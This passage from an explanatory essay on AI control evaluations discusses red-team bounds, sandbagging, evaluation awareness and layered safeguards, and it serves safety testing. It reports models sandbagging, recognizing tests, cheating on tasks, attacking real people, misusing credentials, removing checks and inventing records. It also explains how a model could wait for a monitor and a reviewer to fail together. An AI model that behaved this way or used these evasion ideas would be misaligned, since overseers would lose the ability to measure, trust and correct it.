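A result of 5% is therefore the chance of harm if the model is scheming, not a forecast that harm will occur in 5% of all deployments. If the model had a 1% chance of scheming, the overall risk would be 0.05%. But the developer has no good way to defend the 1%, so the evaluation leaves it out, just as Walske's limit for weapons leaves out the chance of a crash.

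Because a control evaluation assumes that the model may try to subvert its safeguards, a company may pay for elaborate safeguards around a model that would never have attacked them. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* accepts that no plan can be conservative about everything. A stricter policy would be to not build or deploy any very capable model that might be dangerously misaligned, but the essay favors control because control seems more achievable in the political situation its author expects.

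### The best attack tried and the best attack available

Let $V(s)$ be the probability of harm if the model follows strategy $s$. Let $S$ be the set of all strategies open to the model and $T$ the set that the red team tried. Then the worst case $W$ and the red team's result $R$ are

$$W = \max_{s \in S} V(s), \qquad R = \max_{s \in T} V(s).$$

If the model could use every strategy the red team tried, $T$ is part of $S$, so $R$ cannot exceed $W$. The red team's result is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, apart from sampling error. Trying more strategies can raise $R$ but never lower it, and the calculation doesn't show how far $R$ is below $W$.

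More attempts at the same strategies don't help with this. In an invented example, the bookkeeping company's red team tests three strategies 10,000 times each, and a fourth doesn't occur to anyone:

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Measured rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| B | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| C | 10,000 | 11 | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| D | 0 | None | None | 60% |

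The 95% confidence interval for strategy B runs from about 0.3% to 0.5%. With 100,000 attempts, it would narrow to between 0.36% and 0.44%. Both intervals are correct, but they don't cover strategy D, which makes the worst case 150 times the red team's result. A record with no successes would have the same gap, because the rule of three bounds the success rates only of strategies that someone tested.

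Kaur proves a similar point about fixed sets of prompts. A clean result limits the rate of harm on prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. It does not limit the rate in deployment without an assumption linking the test to deployment, because all the harm could come from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all of deployment.

Averaging across attack strategies understates how often the best one succeeds. The red team's three strategies succeeded 0.18% of the time on average, less than half the rate of the best one. Navaie therefore criticizes safety studies that report only average performance under attack.

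### How large the gap has been

Researchers have measured such gaps in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel an image, and by 2018 several groups had published defenses that did well in the groups' own tests. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) asked whether those results were due to strong defenses or weak attacks.

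Uesato and colleagues defined *adversarial risk* as the average damage over all images when each image is given its most damaging permitted change. Computing this exactly is impractical, so researchers run a particular attack and report how much damage it does. The reported figure is "biased downwards" because the attack may miss the most damaging change. Uesato and colleagues call the difference between the true risk and the reported one the model's *obscurity* to that attack.

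They then attacked five published defenses with stronger search methods. Two classifiers that had labeled 75% of images correctly under the original attacks fell to below 10% and to zero. Two others fell from 36% to below 1% and from 15% to zero. For the fifth, which had scored 47%, they could show only that the true figure was lower.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why some attacks miss so many errors. They maximize a quantity that is more convenient than the error rate and never lower than it, but raising this quantity doesn't necessarily cause any errors. A red team could make a similar mistake if it pursued whatever was easiest to score.

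The image researchers also had an easier problem than a control red team has, because they could define exactly which changes to an image they would allow. Nobody can list every strategy open to a model that handles a company's accounts for a year, and Clymer and colleagues think a red team is unlikely to consider them all.

### The bounding-adversary argument

Testers can get an upper limit on the harm a model could do by arguing that the red team is a *bounding adversary*, which Redwood Research describes as "at least as dangerous" as the person or model it replaces. If the bounding adversary can't do more than a certain amount of harm, the real model can't either.

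So far, $V(s)$ has treated the test and the deployment as the same setting, but they usually differ. Let $w_d$ be the highest success rate per attempt that the model could achieve in deployment, $w_t$ the highest it could achieve in the test, and $r$ the red team's best rate in the test. The argument requires that

$$w_d \le w_t \le r \qquad \text{and} \qquad W \le g(r),$$

where $g$ is the testers' rule for converting a success rate per attempt into a probability of harm over the whole deployment. In words, the stand-in must be at least as capable as the model ($w_t \le r$), the test must be no harder to attack than the deployment ($w_d \le w_t$), and the extrapolation must be conservative ($W \le g(r)$). If any of these premises is false, the testers may have only a lower bound.

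#### The stand-in is at least as capable as the model

When a red team stands in for people, testers can compare the two groups' size and skill. In Redwood Research's example, 100 full-time contractors outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. Those contractors couldn't stand in for everyone who modifies openly released models.

Comparing a red team with an AI model is much harder. Balesni and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that the red team is better at defeating safeguards, and doubt that it could be better than a sufficiently capable model. They give reasons why it might have been better in 2024. A red team can learn from a failed attack, while a model that fails in deployment will probably get caught, although some failures could go unnoticed for a long time. The red team can also study the company's security procedures, use tools that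 the model lacks, and get help from weaker AI models that the developer trusts.

Testers can deliberately add to these advantages. Redwood Research lets its red teams study the kinds of task the model will receive, practice against the safeguards and calculate how often to attack, withholding only the exact tasks in the final test. With enough help, a red team may find strategies that no deployed model could use. The test could then overestimate the true worst case, which is what a developer wants from a conservative test.

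But a list of advantages doesn't prove that the red team is more capable overall. Evaluators could get better evidence by planting known weaknesses in the safeguards and counting how many the red team finds, or by hiring a second team that knows nothing of the first team's work. If the second team finds a much better attack, the first was not a bounding adversary, but if it doesn't, both teams may still have missed the same attack.

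The red team's motivation matters as well as its skill. A team whose members would profit from an early release has a reason not to search thoroughly for flaws. Balesni and colleagues suggest tying the team's pay partly to the flaws it finds and not giving its members stock in the developer.

Weapon engineers do not need this premise for their fire tests, because Sandia can surround a warhead with real burning fuel.

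#### The test is no harder to attack than the deployment

Testers can support this premise by comparing what the model can see and change in each setting, how long it can work, and whether it can communicate with other copies of itself. Wherever the settings differ, the test should favor the attacker. A proxy task can therefore consist of easier parts of the real one, as a model that cannot do a necessary part cannot do the whole task.

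A test can differ from a real deployment in ways that are easy to overlook. People who review a model's actions during a two-day test may know that an attack is coming. Balesni and colleagues warn that reviewers in a real deployment may become less vigilant after a long period without incidents. The test could then be harder to attack than the deployment, even if the software were identical. A model that recognized the test, or deliberately underperformed in it, could also invalidate the comparison.

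A control evaluation also covers only the harms its testers thought of. If the bookkeeping company tests only for diverted money, the result gives no upper bound on how much the model could falsify the accounts without diverting money. Balesni and colleagues therefore require the developer to identify all unacceptable outcomes before the tests.

#### The extrapolation is conservative

A strategy that looks best in a single attempt may not be best over a whole deployment. Suppose that the company will shut the model down the first time it catches an attempt. On each attempt, a strategy succeeds with probability $a$, gets caught with probability $c$, and otherwise passes unnoticed so that the model can try again. If the attempts are independent and the model keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before it gets caught is

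$$\frac{a}{a+c}.$$

Here are two invented strategies:

| Strategy | Success per attempt | Caught per attempt | Success before getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Cautious | 0.5% | 1% | 33% |

A red team that tries to maximize its success rate per attempt will choose the bold strategy. Testers who extrapolate from its results will report a 6% risk over the deployment, although the cautious strategy has a 33% chance of success. To avoid this, the red team should maximize the same measure of risk that the developer wants to limit. The testers should also show that their extrapolation holds for any pattern of attempts, not just the one the red team used.

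Their calculation must also allow for sampling error and imperfect elicitation. Redwood Research suggests a safety margin for imperfect elicitation: if the elicited performance could be somewhat too low, the developer can require the result to be well below the acceptable limit. The developer also needs evidence for the size of the margin. In the invented example where the red team missed strategy D, even a tenfold margin would have been far too small.

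Redwood Research limits most of its argument to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. If either changes, the evaluation results no longer automatically apply to the deployment, and the testers have to repeat the evaluation.

### What a success and a failure prove

Interpreting a successful attack requires much weaker assumptions. If one strategy causes harm 20% of the time, the worst case is at least 20%, even if the red team was mediocre. The testers only need to check that the deployed model could use the same strategy and that they scored the outcome correctly. In October, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that, as outside testers, they had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

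A failed attack shows that particular people, with a particular amount of time and help, did not succeed. The developer needs the whole bounding-adversary argument to conclude that the model wouldn't succeed either.

Kaur quantifies this difference for the question of whether a model can produce a given harmful output at all. If testers obtain and reproduce the output, and have a 1% chance of reporting such a finding by mistake, their finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by about 100. If the output is very rare, testing a set of prompts without obtaining it hardly changes those odds.

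### Comparing attack success rates

Testers often summarize their results as an *attack success rate*, which developers use to argue that one system is safer than another, or a new version safer than the last. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound. For a comparison to be sound, both rates must be valid measurements of the same quantity. Their examples come from attempts to make chatbots comply with harmful requests, but control evaluations can have the same problems.

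In one published comparison, a new attack method had a success rate of 89% and an established one had 31%. The researchers had given the new method 392 answers per request and counted a success if the highest-scoring answer was harmful. They had judged the established method on a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98.$$

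The new method may still be better, but comparing the two rates can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and sampled 50 answers to each, without any attack method. A judge rated at least one answer harmful for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods scored 88% on the same model, and many scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a high success rate may come mostly from the number of tries.

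The scoring can also mislead. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as harmful. On average, the measured rate will be

$$t\alpha + f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give harmful answers 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. The judge recognizes 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, while the figures for the second system are 76% and 16%. The systems are equally safe, and the measured difference comes only from the judge's errors. Collecting more answers would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct them.

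Sometimes a success rate is misleading because of the requests used to measure it. One study reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's rules were supposed to prohibit. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

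Even a simple fraction can be ambiguous. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

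Suppose two developers report control evaluations in which the red team succeeded 2% and 5% of the time. The developer with the lower figure may have better safeguards, or may have given its red team a week instead of three months. The comparison is more informative if the same red team attacks both systems with the same tasks, time and scoring. The red team must also be free to develop new attacks for each system. If it reuses attacks designed for different safeguards, the success rate may be lower because the attacks don't fit the system, as happened with the image classifiers, and not because the worst case is better.

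## Whether elicitation reaches a model's full ability

A red team may carry out its attacks with the model the developer wants to deploy, or with a version trained to comply with every request. If that model could do better than it does in the test, the red team's best rate $r$ may fall below $w_t$, the best rate the deployed model could achieve, and the bounding-adversary argument fails.

If elicitation falls modestly short of a model's full ability, a test can greatly understate how often an attack would succeed. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and the model must get all of them right. If the model can complete each step 95% of the time, the attack succeeds 60% of the time. If it completes each step only 80% of the time in the test, the measured success rate is 11%, less than a fifth of the true rate.

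### Why a model may show less than it can do

The most common reason a test understates a model's ability is that the testers gave the model poor instructions, poor tools or too little time. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped every run after 15 hours, it would have recorded a failure in at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, even though the model could succeed with more time. AISI noted that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results further.

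AISI called its figures a "conservative estimate" and "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Here "conservative" means that the models' true ability is probably higher, whereas in a safety argument it means that the estimate of danger is probably too high. A developer who used a conservative capability estimate as a conservative safety bound would therefore probably underestimate the danger.

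Testers often have little time to study a model before its release. Some told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, and that the computing for each test cost more (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

Other causes lie in the model. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and some reluctance may remain even in a version trained to comply with everything. Some Claude models frequently refused to help with safety research in UK AISI's earlier tests, but Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, two models from 2026, almost never did. A half-hearted attempt is harder to notice than an open refusal because it can look like a lack of skill.

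Because a model learned from human writing, it may also do a task the way a person would when a different method would suit it better. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, where AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as humans did. Agents that checked only as often as the humans would probably have done worse.

*Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A misaligned model might sandbag to improve its chances of deployment or to reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report, as summarized in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. People could also instruct a model to sandbag. For a control evaluation, sandbagging is the most troubling cause of incomplete elicitation because the model would underperform most on the most important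 tests.

### The argument that training removes underperformance

A developer could start with a *helpful-only* model, a version trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. This training should remove any underperformance that shows up while it is under way. Reluctance, for instance, should disappear if the training includes some dangerous tasks. Redwood Research expects that sandbagging might survive, because a model could confine it to a few important tests that never come up in training. The developer would then need separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

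The pattern of a model's scores can be evidence of sandbagging. A sandbagging model might fall below the trend set by earlier models, or fail easy questions while passing hard ones. The gap is easier to notice if the model sandbags on only a few tasks, but if it sandbags on many, the developer's engineers are more likely to remove the behavior by accident while trying to improve the model. Scores can only be used this way when people know what to expect, and nobody has a good idea of how well a new model should do at defeating a new safeguard.

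Another source of evidence was that models seemed barely able to reason about deceiving a tester when Redwood Research published the argument. This is no longer true, at least of the strongest models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI reported that Astra could underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to.

If a developer can't rule out sandbagging, it can train the model further on the dangerous task itself and then measure its performance. Redwood Research's argument that this works has three steps:

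1. If the model would underperform in the test, it would also underperform during the training.
2. Underperforming during the training earns the model a worse score.
3. Training removes behavior that earns a worse score, and the improvement carries over to the test.

Each of these can fail, for rather different reasons.

**Too few tasks.** Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to the test. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that the task ends up in the test, where training never touches it. If it sandbags on two, the chance that both end up in the test is

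$$\binom{8}{3} \Big/ \binom{10}{5} = \frac{56}{252} \approx 22\%.$$

This would rarely happen with thousands of tasks, but developers may have only a handful. They may also deliberately train on tasks that differ from the test, because training on the exact task might teach the model a skill it didn't have. A model that can tell a human's demonstrations from its own work might imitate the demonstrations during training but still hold back when working alone.

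Training penalizes underperformance only if the people or programs scoring the model can recognize it, or if the human demonstrations are at least as good as what the model could do. It helps that humans can spend a week on an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes, but they may still fall short on tasks where a model has an unusual advantage, such as a memory of much of the internet. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that score well, can find methods that no human would demonstrate. But there may be too many possible strategies to search.

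There is good reason to expect training against sandbagging to work, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse", and developers can train a model out of refusing with very few examples. Rare sandbagging is harder to remove. If a model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, correcting this raises its average success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training provides only a weak signal for correcting it, even though the model's ability on that task might determine whether it is dangerous.

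A model learning by trial and error might also avoid strategies that would score well, so that training never reinforces them. Redwood Research thinks overseers can often counter this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. A model might even interfere with how training changes it, though Redwood Research considers this speculative and thinks it would require very advanced abilities. A less speculative worry is that future models may be able to learn on the job over weeks, an ability that short training runs could neither produce nor reveal.

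Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Researchers can study it by building models that they know underperform and checking whether elicitation recovers the missing ability.

### Five models, two of them underperforming

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a study as a contest at AISI, with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two scored at least ten percentage points below their true ability on at least one test, and the red team could prove this by restoring the ability. The other three were benign, but two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

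The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use *probes*, simple programs that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that any benign model was. Here are its overall levels of confidence that each model was sandbagging:

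| Model | What it was | Before training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on a hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly before it could train them and two afterwards. Calling every model benign would have been right for three. At first the team raised false alarms about all three benign models and was confident that only Cedar, which was not benign, was fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required 90%, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the errors were still serious.

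Expectations can mislead testers, as they did with Yew. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had and knew to be benign. It had been padded to look larger, so the team expected more from it and found its ordinary failures suspicious.

The game was deliberately hard. In an easier trial game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and flagged none of the three benign ones.

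#### What prompting and training recovered

Prompting was a poor guide to whether a model was hiding ability. The blue team tried many prompts, including some it didn't expect to help, such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Cedar, which was hiding ability on many tests, improved less than Yew, which was hiding nothing. Prompting raised Oak's score on the hacking test by eight points, and the team correctly suspected Oak as a result, but benign models often improved by as much or more.

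Training worked far better. Training Cedar repeatedly on a single example of a stronger model solving a test problem restored all of its missing performance. Oak went undetected because the team ran out of time to try this on its hacking test. In a later check, the same training raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

Training also improved some models that were not hiding any ability. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team continued to suspect it. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always made the same moves, so a model could repeat the same winning moves.

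These false alarms matter less for a control evaluation than for the contest, where the blue team had to say which models were sandbagging. A control red team only needs the model to perform at least as well as it would in deployment, whatever was holding it back. Sandbagging had hidden only 13 points of Oak's ability, so a gain of 35 would have overstated the hidden ability, but overestimating errs on the safe side when setting an upper bound.

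The results also support the condition that training must cover the test. Training on one test improved Cedar's performance on others because Cedar sandbagged broadly, but this approach didn't work reliably on a model that sandbagged on only one kind of task. Training the models to stop refusing recovered none of the hidden ability in either.

It is unclear how far this success extends. Elicitation worked on both sandbagging models in the final game, but by the calculation behind the rule of three, two successes in two trials can't rule out a failure rate of 78%. Both models also came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models built to underperform may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags because of its own aims, since such a model might adapt to the attempt. Most of the tests had clear right answers, unlike an open-ended attempt to defeat a company's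 safeguards. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model, so a developer testing the strongest model in the world would have to get them from somewhere else.

### Models that suspect a test

A model can strategically hold back in a test only if it recognizes that it is, or may be, being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*, and it has become common.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in the institute's tests. Anthropic's stricter measure, which relies on tools that read a model's internal activity, counts a conversation only if awareness of a test shaped something the model chose to do. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports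 that this happened in 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations with Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations. The share was highest in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown.

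OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six of the company's models in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures, which are in the last two rows here:

| Models | What the testers counted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
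| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Six OpenAI models, in a test | Wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test | 57% to 84% |
| The same six, in real use | Wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test | 5% to 24% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The last row shows that models also suspect tests where there are none. Unless the figure in real use is much lower, as it was for OpenAI's models, a high figure in tests isn't evidence that a model can recognize them.

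More realistic tests can help for a while. In April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly et al., 2026) reported that none of the models tested could reliably tell simulated tasks from real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting invented data and inconsistent responses from tools, so a test that seemed real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Simulations built from real conversations have the same weakness. According to Business Standard, Anthropic also concedes in its Risk Report that models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

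### What awareness does to behavior

Hsu and Arnesen's study tested whether models respected warnings. All six models respected them less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the opposite of the natural assumption that a model behaves better when it suspects a test.

The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, which would be a reason to ignore the warnings. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, OpenAI found that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its absolute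 scores were wrong.

Other evidence supports the expected effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

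A model might also do something harmful *because* it thinks that nothing is real. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers not to dismiss bad behavior just because the model seemed to think it was in a simulation.

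A model's awareness that it is being tested can make its results look too good or too bad, and a figure like 96% doesn't show which. cheema complains that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior or in which direction. Telling a model that it is in a test, as peralice did, is one simple way to begin measuring this.

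In tests of whether a model misbehaves on its own initiative, the worst case is a model that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test. If such a model is suspicious in 96% of tests, only about 120 of 3,000 clean tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior when unsuspecting is 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% the testers thought they had shown.

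A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem. Its red team openly tells the model to attack, so the evaluation doesn't depend on the model believing that the situation is real. Awareness of being tested matters if the model uses it to decide when to hold back. Such strategic sandbagging requires awareness, but a model can suspect a test in every case and still try its hardest.

### Whether testers would notice

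If elicitation failed, the developer might not find out some other way. OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if GPT-6 Astra tried to sandbag covertly, according to the model's system card, as quoted by Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that Astra was already sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like, though this is one researcher's suspicion rather than a finding.

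In its safety overview, OpenAI adds that its evidence comes largely from tests in which people instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Both qualifications concern the model's inclinations, and neither makes sandbagging easier to detect. The second also relies partly on tests that a sandbagging model could pass. In *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an outside critic found no convincing evidence that Astra was better aligned than Sol and could not rule out that it was faking.

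OpenAI gives AI "auditor" agents a large computing budget to search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their work, and inventing records to replace lost ones. These discoveries show that the audits catch some failures, but not what fraction they miss. To measure that fraction, OpenAI would need to run the auditors on models with known hidden flaws, as Kaur asks of red teams and as in AISI's game.

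Testers' best hope of seeing a model decide to sandbag has been to read its written reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, wants outside testers to have access to models' internal activity, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in writing. Internal access helped in AISI's game, where the probes correctly flagged Cedar. But they also gave false alarms about Baobab, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them.

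### The case that present tests are cautious enough

All this may well overstate the problem for the models that exist now. Control evaluations assume bad intent, and most models probably have none. In one set of UK AISI tests, researchers placed models partway through an act of sabotage to see whether they would continue. Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI urges caution about these results because of evaluation awareness, but the results don't look like those of models that are all intent on sabotage.

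Training-based elicitation also tends to overshoot. It pushed both Cedar and Oak above the abilities they had been hiding, Oak by a wide margin. The two models were harsh tests because the red team built the underperformance directly into them. A model that sandbags without being built to might have to reason its way to that decision in writing, where a monitor could read it. Taylor and Black's team assumed that a model wouldn't need to do so, but in December 2025 they called this assumption "likely over-conservative for today's systems". OpenAI's findings about Astra have since weakened that judgment.

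Assuming that a model has bad intent provides a margin of safety only for claims about overall risk. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of being a schemer, and that a scheming model could defeat the safeguards 20% of the time but sandbags the evaluation and succeeds only 2% of the time. The developer reports a 2% risk, which is ten times the overall chance of harm (1% of 20%, or 0.2%). But a control evaluation is meant to establish the risk if the model is scheming, which is 20%, ten times what the developer reported.

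The two errors cancel when the chance of scheming is 10%. The reported figure overstates overall risk if the chance is lower and understates it if the chance is higher. Anyone relying on this safety margin therefore has to argue that scheming is unlikely, an argument that control evaluations were supposed to make unnecessary. The margin also gives no protection in the one case it was meant for, because a model that would sandbag to weaken its safeguards is already scheming.

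A developer can rely less on the safety margin by training the model on the same tasks the red team will use, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. It could also plant a model known to be sandbagging among those it tests, and publish how much of the hidden ability the developer's elicitation recovers.

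## Whether a bound on accidents carries over to deliberate acts

Suppose a developer solves the problem of elicitation, so that its red team always gets a model's full ability. The red team will still have tried only some of the attacks open to the model. Weapon engineers also test only a few conditions, yet they draw conclusions about accidents that nobody has staged. Their argument depends on four premises:

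1. Accidents happen without regard to what the engineers tested.
2. The safeguards fail independently of one another.
3. Physical laws predict what happens between the tested points.
4. The weapon behaves the same whether or not anyone is observing it.

Donnell explicitly requires a safe design to have independent subsystems and predictable materials. Two other premises are too obvious to need stating for a nuclear weapon, namely that test reports don't affect lightning and that a bomb behaves the same whether or not a camera is recording it. All four premises need a defense when applied to an AI model that might choose when and how to act.

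### Accidents do not seek out gaps in the tests

Accidents happen by chance, so a kind that engineers overlook is no more likely to happen because they overlooked it. When Sandia crashed a mock bomb into a wall at one angle, for example, the test did not raise the chance of a real crash at another angle.

A model trying to defeat its safeguards would find gaps in the red team's testing much more often than by chance, even without information about what the red team had tried. The developer fixes the weaknesses that the red team finds, so a model that searches for whatever works will tend to find one the red team missed.

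This also changes how much a repair helps. If fires account for nine-tenths of a weapon's accident risk, making the weapon fireproof cuts that risk by 90%. But suppose a red team finds an attack that works 30% of the time, and the developer blocks it. If the next-best attack works 25% of the time, a model that finds it can use it instead, so the worst-case success rate falls by only a sixth.

A red team that uses a copy of the model will probably find the same attacks as the deployed model would, which makes a large gap less likely. But the deployed model may have more time than the copy had, or come across information that the copy didn't have.

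Military rules treat knowledge of a weapon's weaknesses as a hazard when guarding against deliberate acts, a precaution that safety engineers don't need against accidents such as fires. A 2024 Department of Defense instruction bars people cleared for "Sigma 14" data, which concerns the weapons' vulnerability to deliberate misuse, from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon.

### One in a million, for an opponent who can wait

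Suppose an AI developer has two safeguards, a monitoring program and a human reviewer, and each fails on one task in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail on one task in a million. A model that attacks on a randomly chosen task therefore has a one-in-a-million chance of success.

Now suppose the model can recognize a task on which both safeguards have failed, and does nothing wrong until one comes along. The chance that it meets at least one such task in a million is

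$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.63.$$

If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each independent task, the chance that it occurs at least once in 3 million tasks is 95%. A popular model might perform that many tasks within a day.

The safeguards in this example are independent, so multiplying their failure rates gives the correct frequency of double failures, but that frequency is no longer the model's chance of success. An opponent might also cause a double failure instead of waiting for one, in which case the safeguards would not be independent. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, use the Goldsboro accident, which defeated three of a bomb's four safety mechanisms, to argue for layered defenses around AI. The layers are still worth having, but a model would have a reason to look for the kind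 of shared weakness that the accident exposed by chance.

The multiplication is easier to defend if double failures are hard to recognize. Suppose the model notices every double failure but also has false alarms, in which it wrongly believes that both safeguards have failed. It attacks the first time it believes this, and the developer shuts it down if it is wrong. If $q$ is the rate of false alarms per task, its chance of success is about

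$$\frac{10^{-6}}{10^{-6} + q}.$$

| False alarms | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| On every task (no ability to recognize failures) | 1 in a million |
| 1 task in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 91% |

The second row also describes a model that can tell when one safeguard has failed but knows nothing about the other. To have even odds, the model must be wrong on at most one task in a million.

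A developer can make recognition harder still by secretly choosing at random which tasks a person reviews. The model then has no way to recognize the unreviewed tasks, so the average failure rate is again a fair estimate of its chance of getting past the reviewer. Testers could check this by asking the red team to predict which tasks will go unreviewed.

However, many failures are not random in this way. A monitor that misses one task in 1,000 may miss the same kind of task every time. A model that learned which kind could wait for such a task or arrange for one to come up. The developer therefore has to show both how often the failures occur and how well the model could predict them.

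### Predicting what nobody tested

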